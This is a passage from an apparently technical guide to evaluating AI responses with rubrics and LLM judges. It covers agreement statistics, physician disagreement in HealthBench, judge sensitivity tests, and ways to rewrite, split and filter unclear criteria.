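|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.91 (Fleiss) | not reported |
| *DRBench Pro* | 0.84 | not compared here |
| *BLUEX v2* | 0.82 | 0.69 and 0.64 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.61 (GPT-4.1) |

In *EUDAIMONIA* and *PRBench*, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In *BLUEX v2*, the judge agreed with the reviewers less than they agreed with each other, mostly because it gave credit to answers that they failed. People could apply those criteria consistently, so ambiguous wording probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

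The *PRBench* figures also show that experts can approve a criterion's wording and still disagree on whether a response meets it. During quality control, an independent expert reviewed each rubric for clarity and validity, and experts agreed on 93.9% of the criteria. But when two experts applied the criteria to responses, their kappa was only 0.59. GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts was slightly higher than the agreement between experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1 (0.802 against 0.813), but neither gap is large enough to matter.

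Concrete wording may explain part of why agreement was much higher in *ProfBench* than in *PRBench*. Many *ProfBench* criteria begin "States that" and name a particular fact. Reviewers also marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. But *PRBench* also required its criteria to be objective and to test one thing each. The two studies also differ in subject, raters and responses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording.

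HealthBench has the most human verdicts and some of the weakest agreement. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, Arora and colleagues found that two physicians agreed 55–75% of the time, as did a model and a physician. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge, had a macro-F1 of 0.709. It therefore matches physicians roughly as well as they match each other. This is a modest standard because physicians mark 77% of the cases as met, and random verdicts at that rate would agree about 65% of the time.

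If physicians split on 22.5% of cases, as another figure from the same data indicates, a typical pair agrees on about 78%. That is above the top of the range, so the two figures probably come from different calculations. At that pass rate, 78% agreement corresponds to a kappa just under 0.4, well below the kappas of the other studies in the table.

### Weak criteria behind a good average

These figures all pool many criteria, which can hide the ones that need attention. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scored students' written answers on several criteria. Agreement on the summed score was stable, but it was low on some criteria and extremely low on how one task's answers handled the conclusion. A rater who is strict on one criterion and lenient on another can still give the usual total. Agreement on the total may be enough if only the total matters, but the rubric's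 author can't tell from it which criterion to rewrite.

Agreement can vary widely between criteria, even in a short rubric. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on seven criteria for replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The average kappa between a judge and the human consensus was 0.66, but for single criteria it ranged from 0.34 with one judge to 1.00 with another.

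Rao and Callison-Burch give a more detailed breakdown for college chemistry answers, which a judge graded against 27 criteria and compared with the original human grades. Kappa over all 819 verdicts was 0.59, but two criteria show how differently a low figure can arise:

- On whether the answer says that elements combine to form compounds, the judge matched the human grade on 27 of 29 answers, and kappa was 0. That happens when one of the two graders gives every answer the same verdict. The sample contained too few failures to test the criterion.
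- On whether the answer "partially explains" how potential energy relates to ionization energy, they matched on only 5 of 32 answers, and kappa was −0.39. The judge tended to credit partial explanations that the human grader had rejected.

The word "partially" may explain some of the second result. The rubric has a separate criterion, worth about twice as much, for a full explanation. The human graders may have reserved the partial criterion for answers that fell short of a full explanation, while the judge may have read it as "at least partially" and applied it to full explanations too. Both readings are reasonable, and an author who saw only the pooled kappa would have no reason to look for them.

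Cochran's small study *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) suggests that judges agree more when criteria are concrete. Cochran registered the hypotheses and rubric in advance, then had two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score two systems' answers to 13 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. This gave 26 pairs of scores for each of four criteria. Cochran compared the judges' scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both judges rank the answers in the same order and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

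| Criterion | Rank correlation between judges |
|---|---|
| Connects findings from two or more papers | 0.81 |
| Forms a unified narrative | 0.65 |
| Names contradictory findings | 0.41 |
| Claims trace back to the source material | 0.04 |

Agreement was highest on the only criterion with a countable definition and close to zero on the one Cochran considers most holistic. On that criterion, GPT-5.4 scored one system higher on average and Gemini scored the other higher, so the winner depended on the judge. Adjusting for Gemini's more generous scores did not increase agreement much. Four criteria are too few to establish that concreteness caused the difference in agreement. Cochran did not deliberately vary concreteness, and notes that the criteria also differed in difficulty and in how often Gemini gave top marks. The correlations also compare only the two models, so they don't measure whether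 either one agrees with people.

The criteria that a rubric's author considers most important are not necessarily the clearest. The 931 criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch sorted by keyword come from a benchmark of research questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash each used them to grade answers from three systems, which gave 2,793 pairs of verdicts. The two models agreed on 78.5% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.53. Kappa was 0.53 for core findings, 0.57 for supporting points and 0.48 for optional details.

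Agreement varied more between the three systems than between the weights. The judges' kappa was 0.65 on the lowest-scoring system and 0.40 on the highest-scoring one, where it was only 0.31 for core findings. Percentage agreement also fell, from 82.9% to 75.4%, so the pass rate alone doesn't explain the drop in kappa. With only three systems this may not generalise, but it is a reason to repeat an agreement study when a new model produces the responses.

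The direction of disagreements is also informative and takes no extra work to count. In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini-3-Flash marked the criterion as met and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Such a one-sided pattern suggests that one judge has a lower threshold. In the pharmacists' example, the disagreements are evenly balanced, which is more consistent with random error or with each rater looking for something different.

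### Repeated verdicts by one judge

A judge can return different verdicts on the same response, so some disagreement between judges is random. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, 2026) measured this randomness by collecting three independent verdicts from GPT-5.5 for each combination of prompt, response and criterion. Across their medical and science datasets, any two of the three verdicts matched about 95% of the time. Kappa averaged 0.87 and AC1 averaged 0.92.

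The judge was less consistent on criteria that between 10% and 90% of responses met. On these, the verdicts matched 88.9% of the time, and 86.0% in the least consistent dataset. These criteria matter most in training, because a criterion that all responses pass or all fail cannot distinguish between them.

The figures give a rough idea of how much disagreement is due to chance. If two judges disagree on 5% of a criterion's verdicts and each contradicts itself about as often, rewriting the criterion is unlikely to help much. If they disagree on 20% but each rarely contradicts itself, they differ systematically, either in how they read the criterion or in how well they can apply it. High self-consistency alone is not evidence that the wording is clear, as the Thai bar exam showed.

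### Estimating agreement without human labels

Human grading is expensive, and a large rubric collection may have thousands of criteria. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses only the judges' verdicts to estimate a criterion's measurability, which is how reliably graders can apply it.

An earlier method kept a criterion only if every judge agreed on every response. With three judges and ten systems to grade, about a quarter of the criteria survived. If each judge independently makes errors at a rate ε, the chance that *K* judges agree on all *M* responses is

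$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)^K+\varepsilon^K\right]^M$$

An error rate of 4.5% is enough to explain why only a quarter of the criteria survived. At the same rate, about 6.5% would survive with 20 systems and 0.4% with 40. The rule would throw out more criteria as more systems were added, even if the wording of the criteria was no worse.

Chen and colleagues instead assume that each criterion has some unknown probability *q* that all the judges will agree on a response. Before seeing any verdicts they treat every value of *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians write as a Beta(1, 1) distribution. Each unanimous response adds 1 to the first number and each split response adds 1 to the second. The estimate is the average of the resulting distribution:

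$$\hat q=\frac{1+n_{\text{agree}}}{2+n_{\text{total}}}$$

For example, if three judges agree on 8 of 10 responses, the distribution becomes Beta(9, 3) and the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75. The criterion passes a threshold of 0.50 but fails one of 0.80. If the judges agree on both of only two responses, the estimate is also 0.75, not 1. This caution with small samples makes the formula useful for criteria that apply to a single prompt and have few responses.

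Chen and colleagues tested the filter on JudgmentBench, a legal benchmark with human verdicts. They compared the judges' majority verdict on each remaining criterion with the human verdict. Kappa was 0.604 with no filter, 0.661 with a threshold of 0.50 and 0.743 with a threshold of 0.80. The filter never used the human labels, so the improvement is not simply a result of fitting to them.

Filtering reduces a rubric's coverage. On a finance benchmark, the 0.80 threshold kept 286 of 624 criteria for tasks that support a decision and 81 of 195 for tasks that weigh evidence, so more than half were lost in both cases. Chen and colleagues do not report how many criteria survived on JudgmentBench, so it is hard to judge whether the gain there was worth the loss. A filtered rubric may also measure something narrower than its author intended, particularly if the hardest requirements to phrase are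 among the most important.

The estimate has other weaknesses as a guide to ambiguity. It does not correct for chance agreement. If three judges were unanimous on 84 of 100 responses for both "safe" and "complete", each criterion would score 0.83 and pass the stricter threshold, even if the judges rarely agreed that a response was unsafe. The estimate also needs at least three judges, and Chen and colleagues found no additional gain on two benchmarks where they had only two judges.

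Agreement among models is also an imperfect substitute for agreement with people. The correlation between a criterion's measurability and its agreement with the reference labels was 0.56 to 0.59 on the finance benchmark, where models also supplied those labels, but only 0.13 on JudgmentBench, where people supplied them. The judges on JudgmentBench marked between 55.6% and 62.9% of verdicts as met, compared with 47.1% for the human reference, and the filter did not fully remove that leniency. Judges may also make the same mistakes, which would raise the measurability of a criterion they all misread. The filter is therefore safer for choosing which criteria a person should inspect first than for deciding which ones to delete.

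## Working out why raters disagree

An agreement study shows which criteria produce conflicting verdicts, but raters can also disagree about a clear criterion, and rewriting it would not resolve the disagreement. Before editing a criterion, the rubric's author needs to find out whether the conflict comes from the wording, the case, the raters or the judge.

### Rival causes and how to test them

The two pharmacists who graded 100 responses to the ibuprofen question gave conflicting verdicts on "safe" 16 times. Several causes could produce those conflicts:

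| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | One pharmacist requires a warning, the other only harmless advice | Have both grade under one stated reading, then under the other |
| Missing context | The user never names the tablet, so each pharmacist pictures a different one | Add the name to the conversation and grade again |
| Borderline response | "Take care with ibuprofen" is almost a warning | Check whether they agree on clearer responses |
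| Knowledge | One pharmacist doesn't know that ibuprofen can weaken water tablets | Give both the same reference and grade again |
| General strictness | One pharmacist fails more responses on every criterion | Compare their pass rates on other criteria |
| Inconsistency | One pharmacist would give a different verdict next week | Have each grade the same responses twice |

Each test should change only one thing. Suppose both pharmacists grade again under the reading "warns of the dangers" and now conflict on 3 responses instead of 16. If grading again under the original wording would have left about 16 conflicts, the wording probably caused most of them. If they instead still conflict on 14, they probably already meant the same thing by "safe", and a new definition would not help.

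The causes also overlap. A borderline response exposes a missing threshold, so a more precise criterion might settle how to score it. All of these problems except a temporary drop in a rater's performance can also affect an LLM judge. The judge can also lack knowledge that the human raters share, or its scores may depend little on the criterion.

### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed HealthBench's 60,896 physician judgments to separate some of these causes. They used variance decomposition, which divides the spread in a set of scores among possible sources. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

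Each verdict counts as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", and the variance of all the verdicts is about 0.18. The method attributes part of that variance to the criterion if answers pass some criteria much more often than others, and part to the physician if some physicians pass more answers than their colleagues. The residual is the variance that remains.

| Source | Variance in verdicts | Share |
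|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the residual to the case, meaning the particular combination of conversation, response and criterion. Their model has no separate term for the case, so the residual includes chance and real differences in quality that both physicians recognise, as well as disagreement.

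The rate of split cases shows roughly how the residual divides. Two conflicting verdicts have a sample variance of 0.5 and two matching verdicts have none, so splits on 22.5% of cases produce an average within-case variance of about 0.11. The amount left after subtracting the physicians' 0.004 is nearly three-quarters of the residual. The other quarter or so reflects some responses being better than others.

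In a second analysis, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the statistical model. This is compatible with the 15.8% figure because a criterion can be hard to meet but easy to judge. For example, if nearly every response fails one criterion and passes another, the two have very different pass rates, but physicians may rarely disagree about either.

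Wording could matter more than this result suggests, because the method only measures differences between criteria. If all 34 criteria were equally vague, the criterion would explain none of the variance in disagreement, even if vagueness had caused every case. Several physicians had also validated the criteria before the analysis, which probably removed the worst wording.

Because a criterion can be ambiguous on some responses and not on others, part of the effect of wording also falls into the residual.

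Another result suggests that differences in interpretation do matter. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for each combination of physician and criterion, it accounted for about half of the 15.8% share previously attributed to the criterion. This means some physicians were consistently stricter than others on particular criteria. Different readings of a criterion would produce this pattern, but so could different attitudes to risk.

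#### Wording and physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas tested wording more directly by having three language models classify the requirements in each criterion as factual, procedural or normative. A normative requirement calls for a value judgment, such as whether a response is appropriate. Physicians disagreed more on criteria with a higher proportion of normative requirements. An increase of one standard deviation in that proportion raised the odds of a split by about 22%.

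The effect is detectable, but the proportion is a weak predictor. A statistical model that combined it with the lengths of the criterion and response had a pseudo R² of 1.2%, where 0 means the predictors give no help. The classification was also uncertain, because the three models agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of about 0.43).

LLM judges show a similar tendency. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted research criteria by keyword and found that two judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts that required critical analysis, compared with 21.5% of all verdicts.

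Individual physicians explained even less of the disagreement. Excluding seven statistical outliers, who were unusually strict, lenient or erratic, lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians split on their cases. Grading within one's own specialty made no detectable difference either, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, so they could have missed a real effect.

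#### Missing context

The clearest result concerns the conversations. Physicians had tagged some of them, in a separate consensus process, by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and a follow-up question could resolve it. Irreducible uncertainty means medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
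|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. These odds were 0.39 (0.28/0.72) for conversations with reducible uncertainty and 0.15 for those with none.

Physicians may agree that the evidence on a treatment is unsettled, and therefore that a good response should admit it. But when a conversation leaves out the patient's age or medication, each physician has to imagine the missing detail. The groups contained different conversations, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The uncertainty tags also explained little of the total variation, with a pseudo R² of 3.4%.

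A benchmark may need to leave the missing detail out of the conversation to test how a model responds when users omit things, as real users do. Among HealthBench's seven groups of cases, physicians disagreed most (30.0%) on those about seeking context. A criterion for such cases needs to specify when a response should ask a question and when it may answer on a stated assumption.

#### What the data cannot settle

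In 94.1% of cases only two physicians gave a verdict, so most disagreements are ties. A tie could mean that one physician made a mistake or that physicians in general are evenly divided. More raters per case would separate these possibilities.

Individual physicians may also often disagree with their own earlier judgments, which HealthBench can't measure. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies they had diagnosed with atypia (abnormal cells) and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

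They also couldn't predict well which cases raters would disagree on. Their best model based on features such as word count had an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a rubric author can't replace the second rater by scanning for suspicious cases.

These averages don't rule out faulty wording in a particular rubric. On the Thai bar exam, Akarajaradwong and colleagues traced the examiners' disagreement to the one question that exposed the gap in the grading regulation. Krippendorff's alpha for the examiners was −0.34 on that question and 0.75 on the other two, where the three main LLM judges also had an alpha of 0.75. The examiner who gave the lowest marks on the disputed question agreed with the others on the other two, so general strictness is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

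### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

People often treat agreement between judges as evidence that a rubric works. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues tested this assumption on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges scored every answer for task quality, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (claims the model made up). Mukherjee and colleagues class only task quality as objective, because graders can verify its requirements.

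The table gives the average correlation between two sets of scores:

| Criterion | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

On linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66%, respectively, of the agreement between people. On task quality, the judges' agreement with people was 88% of the agreement between people.

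These comparisons are between individual raters. Benchmarks often compare a judge with the average of several people instead, which makes the judge look better because averaging removes some of the people's random error. On task quality, averaging people's ratings would raise the judges' correlation with people from 0.42 to 0.52, above the 0.47 between two people.

Mukherjee and colleagues also ran a fairer version of the comparison with an average. They set aside one person at a time and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two. They converted each correlation *r* into an angle:

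$$\theta=\arccos|r|$$

The angle is 0° for a perfect correlation and 90° for no correlation. On task quality, the average judge was 60.7° from the reference and the average person 56.4°, a gap of 4.3°. The gap was 11.0° for linguistic acceptability and 9.3° for hallucinations.

Averaging two judges was enough to match a person on task quality, but on the other criteria even the average of all five fell short. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolated the trend and estimated that even an unlimited number of similar judges would not reach the human level. Averaging cancels out errors that differ between judges, but not errors they share.

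The gap between judge–judge and judge–human agreement is better established than the split between objective and subjective criteria. Only one criterion counted as objective, and hallucination is an odd example of a subjective one, since a claim is either made up or not. The judges and people may have differed in what they knew about the topics. The gap also varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu.

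In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the clauses that judges disputed most. The judges then agreed more with each other, but their judgments came no closer to people's. This is a reason not to use agreement between judges as the test of a rewrite.

Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern when they compared LLM judges with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and no explanation. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The researchers also took the 12 most confident errors that a decision model called Jev made on each dataset, and checked how three LLM judges had graded those items. The judges had given the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent.

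"Wrong" here means different from the human label. Of the 72 confident errors on datasets with several raters, 62 were on items where the human raters had disagreed, so some of the shared errors may match a defensible minority view among the raters.

### Conventions missing from the rubric

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the judges read the level descriptions literally, while the human raters also relied on conventions the descriptions left out. Their clearest example comes from essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. The grammar scale runs from errors "throughout", to "many", "some" and "minimal" errors, to "few or no errors" at the top. Trained raters have seen many learners' essays and know roughly how many errors count as "some" for this group. A judge has only the word "some" and a note that the top level means "native-like facility".

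Jev and the three LLM judges scored grammar one to two levels lower than the raters on average, but they may still have ranked the essays correctly. Across all six traits, Jev's ranking correlated with the raters' average about as well as the two raters' rankings correlated with each other (0.481 and 0.483). Adding one level to every score raised Jev's and the LLM judges' exact agreement with the human labels from 13–30% to 47–60%, close to or above the 51% for a human rater. A judge that ranks responses correctly but scores them all too low probably needs examples of each level more than a new definition of grammar.

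Raters can also apply the same wording differently in different collections of data. Two collections of chatbot conversations used an identical scale for whether a reply was "engaging". In one, raters gave the top mark far more often, and the four judges scored replies 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low. In the other, the judges scored replies at most 0.31 levels too low. The raters may have judged how interesting each reply was relative to others in the same collection, which the judges could not do because they saw only one reply at a time.

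In some cases the human raters departed from the rubric's wording. One criterion required a reply to use a supplied fact well, but 18 replies came from conversations with no supplied fact. The raters marked all 18 as meeting the criterion, and Jev marked 16 of them as failing it. The rubric's author has to decide which verdict they intended before treating either as an error.

LLM judges agreed more closely with human raters when the scale's levels described something visible in the response. All of them did best on essay cohesion, where the scale names features such as transitional words.

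This explanation is exploratory, because Rao and Callison-Burch inferred the conventions from the errors and did not vary the text. Results from a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, are also evidence against it. With the same essay scale and no examples, the Decider's best version matched the human labels 51.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as a human rater. The other judges may share tendencies from training, or may be biased against high marks.

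Giving the same rubric to people with no rater training would help distinguish these explanations. If they also scored the essays too low, the rubric would be missing something that training supplies. If they matched the trained raters, the problem would more likely be with the LLM judges.

### Judges that barely use the criterion

A judge can also produce plausible verdicts without responding much to the criterion. Reversing the criterion and leaving everything else the same is one way to check. A response that meets "warns of the dangers" should fail "gives no warning of the dangers".

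In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with responses from two small models, Gemma and Llama, and a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The judge's verdict flipped as expected for only 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of Llama's, whereas random verdicts would have flipped about half the time.

Most of the unchanged verdicts were "not met" both times, which was the result for 82.4% of all Gemma pairs and 64.7% of all Llama pairs. The judge may have rejected almost everything by default, but the reversed criteria, which another model wrote, could partly explain the result. If "advises the user to stop taking ibuprofen" becomes "advises the user to keep taking ibuprofen", a response that gives neither piece of advice fails both. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the meaning had been reversed, but a fair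 test needs an exact negation, so that every response meets one version and fails the other.

They also ran the opposite experiment, keeping the criterion the same and having a model write one response to satisfy it and one to violate it. The judge graded both correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs. In another 17.8%, it passed the response written to fail and failed the one written to pass. This is evidence that the judge is weak, though some responses may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as they were meant to. The results come from a single 7-billion-parameter judge and may not apply to larger ones.

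In a further test, a classifier predicted the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. This doesn't by itself show a fault in the judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, and knowing the criterion would help to predict physicians' verdicts too.

#### Renumbered scales

Larger judges can also be sensitive to details that should not matter. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and then converted the scores back. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same rating either way.

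They tested seven judges on five benchmarks. Since a judge may change its rating even when nothing else changes, they also ran the original scale twice and used the agreement between those runs as a baseline:

| Judge, on a summarisation benchmark | Same scale twice | Original and reversed scale | Loss from reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |

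Most of GPT-5.4's changes were ordinary inconsistency, while most of Gemma's came from reversing the numbering. Without the baseline, the two judges would look equally sensitive to the numbering. Agreement fell below the baseline in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them.

Six of the seven judges were least affected when grading a summary's consistency with its source, and more affected when grading coherence or relevance. The numbers may influence a rating less when the judge can check the criterion against a text.

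#### Reworded instructions

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, made a similar comparison with paraphrases. They gave 25 judges pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and again compared agreement between the two wordings with agreement between repeated runs of the same wording. Rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 points on factual accuracy and 18.1 points on the coherence of summaries.

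The response format accounted for much of the difference. Judges rated coherence from 1 to 5 but answered yes or no about factual accuracy, and verdicts can change in more ways on a longer scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the coherence ratings into high (4 or 5) and low, the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Binary criteria therefore reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

A judge that rates inconsistently can look stable on this test. One DeepSeek model gave the same coherence rating under both wordings 62.8% of the time, only 0.2 percentage points less often than when it saw identical wording twice. Its ratings already varied so much under identical wording that rewording could hardly lower agreement further. Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded results from their averages when a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

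A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions meant the same thing. If a verdict changes when "complete" becomes "thorough", the judge may be oversensitive to wording, or the two words may suggest different thresholds. Renumbering a scale avoids this problem because the descriptions stay the same.

### An order of checks

Checking the judge first makes sense because these checks need no human grading and a faulty judge makes the later results hard to interpret.

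1. **Repeat the judge's verdicts.** Run the same prompt at least twice, with stored answers turned off. If most of the conflicts are no more frequent than the judge's conflicts with itself, fix or replace the judge.
2. **Reverse the criterion.** Use an exact negation on responses that clearly pass or fail. If the verdicts don't flip, the judge is not applying the criterion, and its disagreements reveal little about the wording.
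3. **Check the human raters.** Have at least two qualified people grade the disputed responses twice, using the same reference material. Their pass rates on other criteria will show whether one of them is strict in general.
4. **Compare the judge with the people.** If the people agree with each other and the judge does not, look for a convention or a fact that the judge lacks. A constant gap in scores suggests that it needs examples of each level.
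5. **Complete the case.** If the people disagree, supply any missing detail about the user and have them grade again. If the conflict disappears, either the conversation needs that detail or the criterion needs a rule for handling its absence.
6. **Fix the reading.** Have the same people grade under each plausible reading in turn. If they agree within each reading but the verdicts differ between readings, the wording is ambiguous and the author has to choose. If they still disagree, more than one verdict may be reasonable, and a sharper definition could hide that.

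## Rewriting an unclear criterion and testing the rewrite

Once the checks show that a criterion's wording causes conflicting verdicts, the rubric writer has to choose one interpretation and state it in the rubric so that judges apply it. The writer can define a term, name the evidence to look for, split a compound item, add anchors, supply context, have the judge score each criterion in a separate call, or drop the criterion. Any of these edits can make the rubric too rigid or change what it measures, so a rewrite needs to be tested before it replaces the original.

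### Rewriting "complete" in stages

Suppose the author of the ibuprofen rubric wants "complete" to cover only the main risks, not how they vary from tablet to tablet or everything a pharmacist would ask about. Each row of the table adds a sentence to the one before it:

| Edit | Wording | Reading it removes | New rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the term | "The response tells the user the main risks of taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets." | Covers all a pharmacist would ask about | A sensible question about kidney disease earns nothing |
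| Exclude a stricter sense | "It need not explain how the risks differ between tablets." | Explains how risk varies by tablet | The detailed answer earns no more than the short one |
| Set a threshold | "The main risks are higher blood pressure, weaker tablets and kidney damage. The response must name at least two." | Any other count or list of "main risks" | A warning about stomach bleeding doesn't count |
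| Add anchors | "'It can harm your kidneys' names a risk. 'Take care with ibuprofen' does not." | A vague caution counts as naming a risk | A judge may expect wording close to the example |

Under the final wording, the short and detailed answers pass and the referral fails. If the threshold were all three risks, the detailed answer would fail because it never mentions higher blood pressure, even though many users would find it the most helpful answer. An author who tests the threshold on a few real answers will notice this problem before it affects any scores.

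A response can also meet the threshold without mentioning kidney damage. If that risk matters most, the author can split the criterion into one for kidney damage and one for the effects on blood pressure. Together, the two will count for more in the total than "complete" did, unless the author divides the original weight between them.

An author who wanted the tablet-by-tablet reading would write the opposite second sentence, and the short answer would fail. The author has to choose the reading, but careful wording can keep that choice from changing during the edit. *MetaRubric* (2026), a method for revising rubrics during training, instructs its editing model to use a response only to find unclear wording, "not to redefine the target". The edit may not add a requirement or weaken one that the response failed to meet. A human editor could use the same rule to resist adjusting a criterion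 until a favourite answer passes.

### Definitions, evidence and intent

A definition works best when it excludes a reading that a judge has used. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a criterion that required a poem to "avoid alliteration". The judge objected to the words "his heart". The criterion's author then specified poetic alliteration, the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, and the judge's verdicts matched the author's on both passing and failing text.

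For factual criteria, Mehta and colleagues put the correct answer in the criterion, so that the judge can compare the response with it instead of relying on memory. "The drug information is accurate" could become "The response says that ibuprofen can make ramipril less effective". This removes any doubt about which drug leaflet to consult, but whoever wrote the criterion has to update it if the medical advice changes.

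Rubric authors at Surge AI, the data company where Mehta and colleagues work, also read several responses to a prompt and restate what the user wants and why before writing any criteria. In one example, a user asks for help with their Spanish but fluently summarises an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A criterion based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. Mehta and colleagues present these methods as lessons from practice and did not test them one at a time.

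Sometimes it is unclear what "met" means for a criterion. Han and Kim found an example while checking their judges on invented conversations. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information, but two judges marked a response consisting entirely of questions as meeting it. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the response failed the first step, then returned "met" on the grounds that the criterion described that failure. A rubric author can avoid this by writing "The response asks the user for more information" and giving it negative points.

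### How far to split a criterion

Splitting a compound item into separate criteria removes the question of whether a response must satisfy every part. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a method for improving a rubric automatically, gives the useful rule that each new criterion must be able to fail while the others pass. "Names a risk to the kidneys" and "warns of kidney damage" break this rule because almost any response that meets one meets the other, so together they would count the same sentence twice.

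Mehta and colleagues argue for splitting criteria only down to the smallest meaningful unit, because smaller pieces can give credit to confidently wrong answers. For example, "warns that the combination can harm the kidneys" could be split into "mentions the kidneys" and "mentions damage". But a response that says "ibuprofen won't damage your kidneys" would meet both of these simpler criteria while telling the user the opposite of the intended warning.

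Separate criteria can also miss how the parts of a response work together. For example, a response may name every risk and still recommend the combination. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a score for the whole response to the scores for individual criteria.

Partial credit is an alternative to splitting, but it gives graders another boundary to disagree about. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with nine human annotators on 303 AI-written research reports. Macro-F1 was 0.72–0.76 for a yes-or-no verdict and 0.53–0.57 when graders could also choose "partially satisfied". Some of that gap arises because random guessing scores lower with more options, about a third with three equally common verdicts and a half with two.

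#### Decomposing and filtering automatically

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) automates the splitting of criteria with a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). A model is shown eight sample responses to the prompt and drafts a rubric. If more than two of the eight satisfy a criterion, the model treats it as too broad and breaks it into finer ones. The program then discards any new criterion that largely repeats another, or that favours a weak model's response over a strong model's. It repeats the cycle until it has rejected 15 proposals. The average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

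They tested the rubrics on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, where a judge has to pick the better response. The table shows how often two judges did so:

| Rubric given to the judge | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Drafted from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Drafted with sample responses in view | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% |
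| RRD, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 64.8% |

A rubric drafted without seeing any responses was worse than no rubric. For GPT-4o, most of the improvement came from showing the drafting model some responses. Splitting and filtering added about 3 points. That gain is hard to distinguish from noise, because the equal-weight result ranged from 66.3% to 70.0% when only the number of rejections before stopping changed. The gain for Llama was about 5 points.

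The choice of sample responses mattered more. The equal-weight score fell from 70.0% to 57.4% when the samples came from GPT-4o alone instead of from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Strong and varied responses probably help because they show where a broad criterion fails to separate good answers.

Shen and colleagues also used RRD rubrics as training rewards. On the hard subset of HealthBench, a small policy (Qwen3-4B) gained 12.5 points on completeness and 5.5 on accuracy. So the method can produce useful criteria, but it doesn't directly address ambiguity, because it splits a criterion when too many responses pass, whether or not graders disagree about them. Its filter also treats the stronger model's response as better, so it could remove a valid criterion on which the weaker model does well, such as brevity.

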